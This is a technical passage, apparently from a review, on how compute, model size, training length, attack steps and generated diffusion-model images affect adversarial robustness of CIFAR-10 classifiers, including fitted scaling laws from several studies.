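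The simplest remedy was early stopping, which means keeping the saved copy of the network that did best during training. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the gains reported for newer algorithms. TRADES, for example, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance over plain PGD training. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7 per cent on the same architecture and against the same 20-step attack. The TRADES result also came from an early copy of the network. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4 per cent.

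They chose these early copies by their accuracy on the test images, which inflated the result slightly. On ResNet-18, choosing with 1,000 held-out training images gave 53.1 per cent, against 53.3 per cent with the test set.

### Size still helped

Enlarging a network, like training it for longer, makes it easier to fit the training data and so might cause robust overfitting. To test this, Rice and colleagues trained networks of depth 28 with width factors up to 20. As the networks grew, the final robust error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. Every network had a large gap between its best and final robust accuracy, but beyond a width factor of about 5 both accuracies improved with size. The best and final accuracies were 56.8 and 48.6 per cent at a width factor of 10, and 58.2 and 51.2 per cent at 20.

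Doubling the width roughly quadruples both the parameters and the compute per image, so the peak rose by 1.4 points for about four times the compute. That is a small gain for that much compute, but training for four times as many epochs would probably have lowered robust accuracy. With only 50,000 images, once a network had reached its peak, it was therefore better to use any further compute on a larger network than on longer training.

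### From real images to generated ones

Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting. They penalised large parameters, blanked out patches of images (Cutout), blended pairs of images (mixup) and added extra images. Only the extra images clearly beat early stopping, which fits the earlier proof that robust classifiers can need far more examples than ordinary ones.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. An ordinary classifier, trained on the labelled images, assigns labels to a large set of unlabelled ones. A second network then trains adversarially on both sets. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pictures from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection in this way, and ResNet-18's peak robust accuracy rose from 53.3 to 59.8 per cent. Each epoch took twice the compute, because half of every batch came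 from the new images. Robust accuracy no longer fell severely after its peak, but it fluctuated so much late in training that early stopping was still useful.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that the same 500,000 images removed robust overfitting completely in WRN-28-10. Their results also compare the effects of images and size:

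| Network | Without extra images | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The extra images added nearly 9 points to each network, while switching to the larger network added less than 3. WRN-28-10 with the extra images beat WRN-70-16 without them by about 6 points, using only a little over a quarter of the training compute. It trained for 800 epochs instead of 400, but the larger network needs over seven times as much compute per image.

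Altered copies of the training images were a weaker substitute. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images of each kind and found each one's nearest neighbour, using a network trained to measure visual similarity. For blended images, the neighbour was a training image 96 per cent of the time and a test image 0.3 per cent of the time. For Tiny Images, the shares were 30 and 29 per cent. Altered copies helped once the researchers also averaged the network's parameters over many training steps. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, then raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy to 57.5 per cent. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) suggests that combining networks saved at different points of one run helps because they have the same overall robust accuracy but make different mistakes.

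The owners of the Tiny Images collection withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced it with images from generative models trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They also tried a much cruder method, fitting a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drawing a million extremely blurry images. Even these images, used in batches with 80 per cent real ones, raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 0.9 points.

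Better generators helped much more. The best was DDPM, a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and makes new ones by denoising pure noise step by step. A million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 54.4 to 60.7 per cent. Of the three generators that Rebuffi and colleagues compared, only DDPM prevented robust overfitting.

Gowal and colleagues argued that a generator trained only on the original images can still help if its images complement the training set instead of copying it. In theory, a network of unlimited capacity requires only that the labels are correct, that no generated image fools the labelling classifier, and that the generated images include some of every kind of realistic image. A network of limited capacity also needs the generated images to occur in realistic proportions.

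They tested this by treating images from another generator, BigGAN, as the real data. When 99 per cent of the training images were blurry Gaussian images and 1 per cent were BigGAN images of all ten classes, WRN-70-16 was 17.4 points more robust than ResNet-18. The difference was much smaller when most training images came from BigGAN, so better data can partly make up for a smaller model.

Their longest runs used 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. ResNet-18 reached 58.5 per cent, above the 57.1 per cent that the much larger WRN-70-16 had achieved without generated images. WRN-28-10 reached 63.4 per cent and WRN-70-16 reached 66.1 per cent. These runs used both more images and more epochs than the earlier ones, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

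Robust accuracy also depends on the implementation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reimplemented the recipe for WRN-70-16 with a million generated images and measured 59.9 per cent, where Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.6. Because implementations can differ this much, comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons between papers.

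### Longer training with a better generator

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept almost the same training method but changed the generator. They used EDM, a newer diffusion model that needs only about 20 noise-removal steps per image. Its FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, was 1.8, compared with 3.3 for DDPM. They could also request images of a specific class, so the images came with labels.

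Image quality affected robustness even when the training compute stayed the same. When the images were generated with five noise-removal steps, their FID was 35.5 and WRN-28-10 reached 57.8 per cent accuracy against AutoAttack. With 20 steps, the model reached 63.4 per cent.

Wang and colleagues fixed the size of an epoch at 50,000 images, so adding generated images to the pool did not add training steps. The number of samples seen was always 50,000 times the number of epochs. In runs with more than a million generated images, an epoch usually contained 10,000 real images and 40,000 generated ones.

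They then trained WRN-28-10 for different lengths, with and without a pool of 20 million generated images, using a batch size of 2,048 in all runs. The last two columns give robust accuracy against AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch | At the best epoch | At the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 86 | 54.57% | 44.89% |
| None | 800 | 88 | 53.13% | 44.58% |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.69% | 63.84% |
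| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.66% | 65.63% |
| 20 million | 1,200 | 1,154 | 66.31% | 66.60% |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.14% | 67.10% |
| 20 million | 2,000 | 1,978 | 67.22% | 67.17% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.31% | 67.30% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked before epoch 90 in both runs, and the longer run had the lower peak. With generated images, the best epoch always came near the end, early stopping made almost no difference, and longer runs did better. Increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised clean accuracy at the last epoch by only 1.1 points, while robust accuracy rose by 3.5.

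The returns from longer training diminished quickly. Going from 400 to 800 epochs added 1.8 points at the last epoch, but going from 1,600 to 2,400 added only 0.2. Five repeats of a shorter run had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the 0.2-point gain is barely larger than chance variation.

### New images and repeated images

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied only the number of distinct generated images. They trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs each time, with 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images per epoch. Each run therefore used 14 million generated images, counting repeats. Dividing 14 million by the number of distinct generated images gives the average number of times each one was used.

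| Distinct generated images | Average views of each | Best epoch | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
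| 50 million | 0.28 | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Every row has the same network, number of steps and training compute, yet final robust accuracy ranges from 45 to 64.5 per cent. For robustness, D alone describes training length poorly, because a step on a new image can improve robust accuracy far more than a step on an old one. Robust overfitting was severe at 140 views per image, slight at 70 and absent at 28.

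Repeating generated images a few times seems harmless. In runs of 1,600 epochs with a batch size of 2,048, robust accuracy was 67.2 per cent with a pool of 50 million images and 67.1 per cent with 20 million, although the network trained on each image 1.3 times on average with the larger pool and 3.2 times with the smaller. With 5 million images, each used nearly 13 times, robust accuracy was 66.3 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that repeating an occasional image made no notable difference. Real images can even recur hundreds of times if they are mixed with enough other images. In the 2,400-epoch run, the network trained on each CIFAR-10 image about 480 times without robust overfitting.

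The size of the pool of generated images also affects how much longer training helps. When Wang and colleagues doubled the epochs from 400 to 800 and the batch size from 512 to 1,024, WRN-28-10 gained 0.6 points with 1 million generated images and 1.35 points with 5 million. A rule for dividing compute between N and D would therefore depend on the pool's size.

### A small network for 2,400 epochs or a large one for 400

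WRN-70-16 achieved the paper's best result, 70.69 per cent, after 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. WRN-28-10 reached 67.31 per cent after 2,400 epochs, more than the 66.1 per cent Gowal and colleagues had obtained with WRN-70-16. Wang and colleagues did not compare the two networks at equal compute, but their published figures allow a rough comparison.

According to Debenedetti and colleagues, a forward pass takes 10.5 billion FLOPs for WRN-28-10 and 77.6 billion for WRN-70-16. Wang and colleagues used TRADES with ten PGD steps, so each image costs about 27 forward passes, as counted earlier. For the small network, the total is

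27 × 10.5 × 10^9 × 50,000 × 2,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOPs.

For the large network at 400 epochs, it is

27 × 77.6 × 10^9 × 50,000 × 400 ≈ 4.2 × 10^19 FLOPs.

The formula 7822ND gives the same totals to within about one per cent.

| Network | Epochs | Generated images | Batch size | Training FLOPs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 20 million | 2,048 | 3.4 × 10^19 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
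| WRN-70-16 | 400 | 1 million | 512 | 4.2 × 10^19 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WRN-70-16 | 800 | 5 million | 512 | 8.4 × 10^19 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 50 million | 1,024 | 2.1 × 10^20 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The small network used about 19 per cent less compute than the large one at 400 epochs and was 1.8 points more robust. It also had slightly higher clean accuracy.

Two other differences could explain part of this lead. The small network had 20 million generated images and the large one had a million. At 400 epochs and a fixed batch size, the extra images added 0.9 points for WRN-28-10. If they added as much for WRN-70-16, the lead would shrink by about half, and possibly by more, since a larger network may well make better use of extra images. The batch sizes also differed by a factor of four, but the effect is probably small and its direction is unclear. In a direct test on WRN-28-10,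 the larger batch added 0.3 points. In the 400-epoch runs with 20 million images, robust accuracy was 0.6 points lower with the larger batch, although the share of real images also changed slightly.

The difference in images is partly unavoidable, because a longer run needs more of them. With only a million, 2,400 epochs would have trained the small network on each generated image about 84 times, enough to risk robust overfitting. The longest run of WRN-28-10 on a million images lasted 800 epochs and reached 63.96 per cent, 1.6 points below the large network, using about a quarter of the compute. It is unknown whether the small network could have matched the large one on those images with longer training.

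Generating images also takes compute, which the FLOP totals leave out. Debenedetti and colleagues considered this compute negligible, partly because many training runs can share the same images, but it is substantial for a single run. Based on Wang and colleagues' timings, generating 20 million images takes about 175 GPU-hours, and training the small network for 2,400 epochs takes about 550. Training the large network for 400 epochs takes about 530 GPU-hours, plus 44 to generate 5 million images, from which the researchers selected 1 million for training. In total, the small network took about a quarter more GPU time than the large one, even though its training used fewer FLOPs.

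A shorter run of the small network avoids this problem. With 5 million generated images, and so the same generation compute as the large network, WRN-28-10 reached 66.34 per cent after 1,600 epochs. It was still 0.8 points ahead of the large network, with 46 per cent fewer training FLOPs. The larger pool of images could account for about that much of a lead. If so, the two networks would be roughly level, with the smaller one using about half the compute.

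At higher budgets, the larger network did better. WRN-70-16 at 800 epochs used about 2.5 times the compute of the small network's longest run and was 0.6 points more robust. At 2,000 epochs, it used about six times the compute and was 3.4 points more robust. The small network had gained almost nothing from its last 800 epochs, so more training was unlikely to close that gap. WRN-70-16 may not have been the best size for the larger budget, and Bartoldson and colleagues later compared it with a smaller network at equal compute.

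## 2023: The first measurements of what extra compute buys

The comparison of WRN-28-10 with WRN-70-16 rests on a few runs that Wang's team made for other purposes. In December 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues published a systematic measurement of how robust accuracy grows with training compute. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than ten thousand GPU-hours, and found that robust accuracy grew very slowly as compute increased.

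### The best run at each level of compute

They trained one network for every combination of these options:

- WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 or WRN-70-16, which range from 36 million to 266 million parameters
- 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 PGD steps per training image
- 100 epochs, or 400 epochs with the parameters averaged over many training steps
- the plain PGD training loss or TRADES
- no generated images, or a million of the DDPM images from Gowal's team
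- one of two activation functions, ReLU or the smoother GELU

Most of the variation in compute comes from network size, training length and attack steps. The largest network takes 7.4 times as many FLOPs per forward pass as the smallest, 400 epochs take four times as many as 100, and ten-step TRADES takes about 5.4 times as many per image as one-step plain training. The run that used the most compute therefore used roughly 160 times as much as the run that used the least.

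Debenedetti and colleagues divided this range into 19 equal bins, kept the run with the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a power law to the winners:

accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01.

The fit has an R² of 0.76, meaning that it accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the best runs. (The constant only makes sense if compute is in a large unit, probably trillions of FLOPs, but the unit does not affect the exponent.)

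Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which raises 60 per cent to 61.4 per cent. At that rate, going from 60 to 70 per cent would take about five million times the compute. This extrapolation is very rough because the published exponent, 0.01, has only one significant digit. With an exponent of 0.015, the increase would take about 29,000 times the compute, and with 0.005 it would take more than ten trillion times.

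Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that more compute alone is unlikely to solve the problem, and that it helps adversarial training less than ordinary training. They based the second claim on published scaling laws and did not train ordinary networks themselves. Such laws usually describe loss or error, which can fall quickly while accuracy rises by a small percentage. But the robust result still looks poor when measured by error. Going from 60 to 61.4 per cent accuracy with ten times the compute cuts the error from 40 to 38.6 per cent, a relative fall of only 3.5 per cent.

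### Attack steps as a third use of compute

A developer can also use compute to strengthen the attack during training. In the formula C = kND, k depends on the number of PGD steps. Plain PGD training with K steps uses about as much compute per image as 2K + 3 forward passes, so cutting K from 10 to 1 reduces this from 23 passes to 5. The same budget is then enough for 4.6 times as many samples, or for a network that uses 4.6 times as much compute per forward pass.

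*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) measured what the steps contribute. The table's last column gives results for training with extra images from the Tiny Images collection.

| PGD steps | Forward passes per image | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 33.5% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 7 | 47.8% | 53.9% |
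| 4 | 11 | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 8 | 19 | 50.1% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 23 | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| 16 | 35 | 51.3% | 58.9% |

Going from 4 attack steps to 10 roughly doubled the compute and added 2.9 points of robust accuracy, with or without extra images. Going from 10 to 16 increased compute by half and added only 0.5 points. Widening the network from WRN-28-10 to WRN-28-15 takes about 2.25 times the compute, and it added 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 alone and 1.4 with extra images. Doubling the training length lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 alone (from 200 to 400 epochs) and by 1.4 with extra images (from 400 to 800). In this setting, the best use of compute was first to reach eight or ten attack steps and then to enlarge the network. Large pools of generated images later made longer training worthwhile too.

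Some images need fewer attack steps than others. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) describes a method that stops each attack a set number of steps after it first fools the network. Allowing more than about two of these extra steps made ResNet-18 and a smaller network almost no more robust, while clean accuracy kept falling.

### Weaker attacks and more updates

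The method in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is one of two that save compute on the attack and use it for more parameter updates. It computes the gradients for both the image and the parameters in a single backward pass, then changes both at once. Each image gets only one attack step per update, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training.

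With m = 8, a WRN-32-10 took 785 minutes to train, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Its robust accuracy was 46.3 per cent, slightly above the PGD-trained network's 45.5 per cent. With m = 2, robust accuracy was 33.4 per cent, so the attack still needed several repeats to build up.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack with one large step that researchers had dismissed as too weak for training, but started it from a random alteration within the limit. They compared training methods on a small residual network, using a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic for all of them.

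| Training method | Time to reach 45% robust accuracy | Time for a longer run | Robust accuracy after the longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 6.3 minutes (15 epochs) | 12.2 minutes (30 epochs) | 46.1% |
| "Free", m = 8 | 17.4 minutes (80 epochs) | 20.9 minutes (96 epochs) | 46.2% |
| Seven-step PGD | 17.5 minutes (10 epochs) | 68.8 minutes (40 epochs) | 50.7% |

To reach 45 per cent, a weak attack with more updates was clearly the better choice. Doubling the length of single-step training then added only about one point, while the long PGD run finished 4.6 points higher. Wong and colleagues described single-step training as equally effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8 per cent that Mądry's team had published, but not compared with the improved PGD run by Wong's team. Wong's team did not run single-step training for the same 69 minutes, which would have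 allowed more than 160 epochs.

Such a long run might also have collapsed. A network trained with single-step attacks can suddenly lose all its robustness to PGD, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one case on ResNet-18 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Within one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent.

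The single-step attack computes one gradient and relies on the loss rising in that direction all the way to the limit. During the collapse, the loss around each image becomes so uneven that this no longer holds. The attack then produces a harmless alteration, although harmful ones exist nearby. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this unevenness by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the limit. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

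A random start makes the average alteration smaller, which prevented the collapse with Wong's settings up to a limit of 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero. "Free" training and two-step PGD also collapsed at larger limits. Using a smaller network does not prevent the collapse, since it occurred even in a network with a single layer of four filters.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse by adding GradAlign, a penalty for gradients that point in different directions. The penalty made single-step training about three times slower, roughly as slow as training with six PGD steps, which removed most of the time saved. With it, training for up to 200 epochs caused no collapse, but robustness still declined slightly after 30 epochs. Catastrophic overfitting is therefore a separate problem from the slower robust overfitting that Rice's team found, and a long run with a weak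 attack can suffer from both.

Researchers are still working on attacks that take little compute. *SORA* (2026) uses plain FGSM training as a baseline for testing whether newer methods avoid the collapse, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) provides a common framework for comparing fast methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to parameter drift that does not show up in the training loss.

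### Which choices mattered most

Debenedetti and colleagues compared the effects of their options by fitting a model made of many small decision trees to 70 per cent of their runs. The model predicted the robust accuracy of the remaining runs well. Its most useful predictors were generated data, the training loss and the number of parameters.

Robust accuracy depended heavily on the loss and on parameter averaging until generated images were added, which made those choices matter less and network size matter more. Gowal and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on ImageNet, where five million generated images added 0.9 points to ResNet-152 but only 0.2 to the smaller ResNet-50. This is probably because a shortage of images limits networks of every size, and a larger network can make better use of its capacity when it has more images.

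Two of the three most important choices, training on generated images and using the TRADES loss, add little or nothing to the FLOP count. Generated images replace real ones in a batch, and with ten attack steps TRADES needs only 8 per cent more compute than the plain loss. Low-compute runs could therefore already use both, which helps to explain why the curve of best accuracy is so flat.

The ranking provides little evidence about the effect of longer training, because every 400-epoch run also used parameter averaging and no 100-epoch run did. Averaging alone can matter a good deal. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, it added 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 without extra epochs.

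### How far to trust the exponent

The most serious doubt concerns the implementation. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14 per cent, and the reimplementation of the recipe from Gowal's team fell 3.7 points short of the published result. The original used a different smooth activation function, SiLU, and a different optimiser for the attack, and Gowal's team reported the better of two runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since ten repeated runs by the same team, without generated images, varied by only about 0.4 points.

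Under the fitted law, a gap of 3.7 points corresponds to about a 375-fold increase in compute, which is more than the full range the experiment covered. If the unknown cause lowered the results of every run by a similar amount, the exponent would hardly change. If it lowered the results of large networks or long runs more, the true exponent would be higher.

Chance could still affect the slope. The fitted curve rises by only about three points from the runs that used the least compute to those that used the most, and each combination of settings had a single run. Choosing the best run in each bin also favours runs that scored well by chance.

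The supply of images is another limit, since no run had more than a million generated ones. Gowal's and Wang's teams trained with larger pools, and their results imply higher exponents:

| Network and team | Change in training | Compute | Robust accuracy | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, Gowal | 400 to 2,000 epochs, 1 million to 100 million images | 5× | 63.6% to 66.1% | 0.024 |
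| WRN-28-10, Wang | 400 to 2,400 epochs, 20 million images throughout | 6× | 63.8% to 67.3% | 0.029 |
| WRN-70-16, Wang | 400 to 2,000 epochs, 1 million to 50 million images | 5× | 65.5% to 70.7% | 0.047 |

These exponents are two to five times as large as the 0.01 that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted. With an exponent of 0.047, ten times the compute would raise robust accuracy from 60 per cent to about 67. Each exponent comes from only two runs, and in the first and third rows part of the gain comes from the extra images. Still, the results suggest that 0.01 fits training with a limited supply of images better than it fits adversarial training in general. Debenedetti and colleagues also noted that robustness scaled much better with generated data than without it.

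The formula also has no ceiling, so with enough compute it predicts an accuracy above 100 per cent. That would take about 10^22 times the compute needed for 60 per cent, so this error alone has no practical effect. But a curve that levels off at 65 per cent and one that levels off at 90 could both fit a rise of three points, and they would give very different forecasts.

### Why the curve does not give the split

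Even a perfectly measured curve of best accuracy against compute would leave the choice between size and training length open. Suppose that robust loss follows the form L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. With the best split at every budget, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the loss above E falls as

C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

Swapping the values of α and β leaves this exponent unchanged but reverses the advice on how to split the compute. With the values 0.25 and 0.5 from the earlier hypothetical example, the loss above E falls by about 32 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, whichever value α takes. If α is smaller, most of the extra compute should go to a larger network, and if β is smaller, most should go to more samples.

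To find the split, researchers have to record the N and D of the best run at each budget, as Hoffmann's team did for language models. The 320 runs included only four network sizes and two training lengths, so the true optimum could easily lie between the tested values. The number of attack steps also varied, so a run might have won because its attack used less compute or was stronger, rather than because it balanced N and D better. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues fixed the attack at ten steps, varied size and data over a finer grid, and fitted a law with a separate term for each.

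## 2024: A fitted law for dividing robust training compute

Bartoldson and colleagues applied the Chinchilla study's method to adversarial training. They trained networks of many sizes on different numbers of images, fitted formulas to the losses, and worked out the best split between model size and training samples for each compute budget. Every run used the Wang team's recipe, with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss. With good training images, the best model size and number of samples grew with compute at roughly the same rate, as they do for language models. With poor images, more of any extra compute should go to model size.

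### Eight networks and seven sets of images

The networks were wide residual networks, from WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to WRN-82-16 with 316 million. The training images came from EDM, the diffusion model that Wang's team had used; PFGM++, a related model; and discriminator guidance, in which a second network steers the generator towards more realistic images. Some EDM images were made deliberately worse by using fewer noise-removal steps.

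| Generator | Steps | FID | Samples seen, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 5, 10, 30 |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 5, 10, 30 |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 5, 10, 30 |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |
| Discriminator guidance | 20 | 1.65 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |

Eight networks and 29 combinations of generator and length make 232 runs. Together with some additional runs, the project used more than 10^22 FLOPs.

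The runs used for the fits trained only on generated images, nearly all of them just once. A run on 5 million images repeated about 120,000 of them because the batches did not divide evenly into epochs, and interrupted jobs caused a few more repeats. D therefore measures both training length and the number of distinct images, as it did for Chinchilla, and robust overfitting from repeated images could not distort the results.

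Bartoldson and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate in a preliminary search. Longer runs used larger batches and lower learning rates, but the settings did not vary with model size. Porian's team had found that optimiser settings should vary with model size too, so this is a possible source of error.

The networks also differ in shape. Huang's team had found that robustness peaks when the ratio of total blocks to the sum of the widening factors is about 2.3. Among these eight networks, the ratio ranges from 0.3 for WRN-28-12 to 3.3 for WRN-82-4. A formula that includes only N treats any effect of shape as an effect of size.

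### Why the constant is 7822

Training these networks takes 7,822 FLOPs per parameter per image, compared with about 6 per parameter per token for a language model. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine in this difference, because each step uses as much compute as 27 forward passes instead of 3.

The rest comes from convolution. A wide residual network for CIFAR-10 has three stages, which work on grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions. Each layer applies its parameters at every position, so a parameter does its work 1,024 times per image in the first stage, 256 times in the second and 64 times in the third. The number of channels doubles from one stage to the next, which gives each layer four times as many parameters. The average over all parameters is therefore about

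(1 × 1,024 + 4 × 256 + 16 × 64) / 21 ≈ 146 positions.

With one multiplication and one addition at each position, a forward pass should take about 292 FLOPs per parameter. The measurements of Debenedetti and colleagues give the same figure for both WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16. Multiplying 292 by 27 gives about 7,900, within one per cent of the fitted constant.

This average does not depend on depth or width, so one constant works for the whole family of networks, though it would not work for a vision transformer. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, also treat the constant as specific to an architecture.

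### Reading the best split from the training curves

The first fit uses no formula for the loss. For each generator, Bartoldson and colleagues took the lowest loss any network reached at each of 1,000 levels of compute. They discarded a level if some network had reached a lower loss with less compute. They then fitted power laws to the N and D of the remaining points.

With the worst images, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best number of samples as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With PFGM++ images, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43. As the images improved, both exponents moved towards 0.5 and the loss fell.

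The values for the worst images match those in the 2020 study of language models, probably by coincidence. The 2020 values came from counting conventions and poorly matched settings, whereas here the recipe stayed the same across generators and the image quality changed.

### A formula that includes image quality

The second fit starts from the Chinchilla formula and lets two of its terms depend on FID:

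L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′, where B′ = B·(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E·(1 + FID)^ε.

Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted A, B, E, α and β to the runs on the best images. Keeping those values, they fitted ε and ζ to EDM images made with 7, 10 and 20 steps. The result was

A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16, ζ = −0.28.

The formula also predicted the losses for PFGM++ and six-step EDM images, which were not used to fit it. It fitted badly when the data included the worst images.

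Worse images raise the floor E′, the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and samples, because ε is positive. They also lower B′, since ζ is negative, so further samples can remove less loss. Only the change in B′ affects the best split, because E′ doesn't depend on N or D.

The formulas for the best split are the same as for Chinchilla, with 7822 in place of 6 and B′ in place of B. The published exponents, a = 0.48 and b = 0.52, depend only on α and β, so in this fit image quality does not affect how fast N and D should grow with compute. Worse images do lower B′, which makes the best model size at each budget proportional to (1 + FID)^0.6.

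Putting the published constants into these formulas gives the following values for a budget of 10^20 FLOPs, about half of what Wang's team used for their best network.

| FID | Best model size | Best number of images | Images per parameter | Floor E′ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 million | 352 million | 9.7 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 1.65 | 65 million | 197 million | 3.0 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
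| 6.79 | 123 million | 104 million | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 14.26 | 184 million | 69 million | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The sizes are approximate because the published constants are rounded. At the budget of Wang's best network, the rounded constants give an optimum of 93 million parameters, while Bartoldson and colleagues give 79 million. The first row is an extrapolation, since no generator had an FID below 1.65.

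Image quality matters far more than a precise division of the budget. Within the tested range, improving the FID from 6.79 to 1.65 roughly halves the best model size and almost doubles the best number of images. It also lowers the predicted loss by 0.08, a reduction that would take about 400 times the compute with the worse images.

### The compute for making the images

The constraint C = 7822ND counts only training compute. Since the networks saw each image once, every extra training sample required generating a new image. Based on timings from Wang's team, generating an image took about twice as much GPU time as one training pass over it with WRN-28-10, which has 36.5 million parameters. Generation therefore adds roughly as much compute per image as training another 70 million parameters.

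If a developer generates all the images for a single run, the extra compute shifts the best split towards larger networks. Replacing N with N + 70 million in the constraint and minimising the loss again moves the best split at 10^20 FLOPs from 65 million parameters and 197 million images to about 130 million parameters and 64 million images. This estimate is rough because it treats GPU time and FLOPs as interchangeable. The shift is much smaller if several runs share the images or if the network trains on each image a few times, which experiments by Wang's team suggest is harmless.

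A more complete law would need separate terms for samples seen and distinct images. Bryant and Liu fitted such a law to ordinary training. One penalty in their law falls with the total number of samples seen, and another falls with the number of distinct examples but rises with model size, because larger networks overfit more easily. When distinct examples are expensive, their law favors training a smaller network for more epochs on less data. They tested it on residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, among other settings. It predicted the loss better than the Chinchilla formula did for runs with more compute than those used in the fit. They did not test adversarial training, where repeating images too often is especially harmful.

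### When poor images limit the value of more data

The third fit covers all seven generators. Its data term can fall only so far if the images are poor:

L = A/N^α + (B/D + (Q·FID)^(κ/β))^β + E′, where E′ = E + ε·ln(1 + FID).

The constants are A = 6.0, B = 7,000, E = 0.52, Q = 0.007, α = 0.24, β = 0.22, κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.04. As D grows, B/D approaches zero and the data term approaches (Q·FID)^κ, which is about 0.43 for the worst images and 0.07 for the best.

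Adding images helps little once B/D is smaller than the quality term beside it. With the published constants, the two terms are equal at about 300,000 images for the worst generator and roughly a billion for the best, though the second figure could be off by a factor of two or three because of rounding. Every run on the worst generator's images used at least 5 million, far more than 300,000. By the formula, going from 5 million to 30 million of these images lowers the loss by only about 0.005.

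This explains why poor data shifts the budget towards size. Far past the crossover, what is left of the data penalty above its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/D, as if β were 1. A penalty that shrinks so quickly needs little extra compute, and the usual formula then gives

a = 1/(1 + 0.24) ≈ 0.81 and b ≈ 0.19.

The training curves for the worst images gave 0.73 and 0.27, which is fairly close.

With good images, the third fit gives similar growth rates for N and D at low budgets. At very high budgets, it also assigns most of the extra compute to model size, because even at an FID of 1.65, image quality eventually limits the value of more images. With perfect images, this limit disappears, and the exponents are 0.47 and 0.53.

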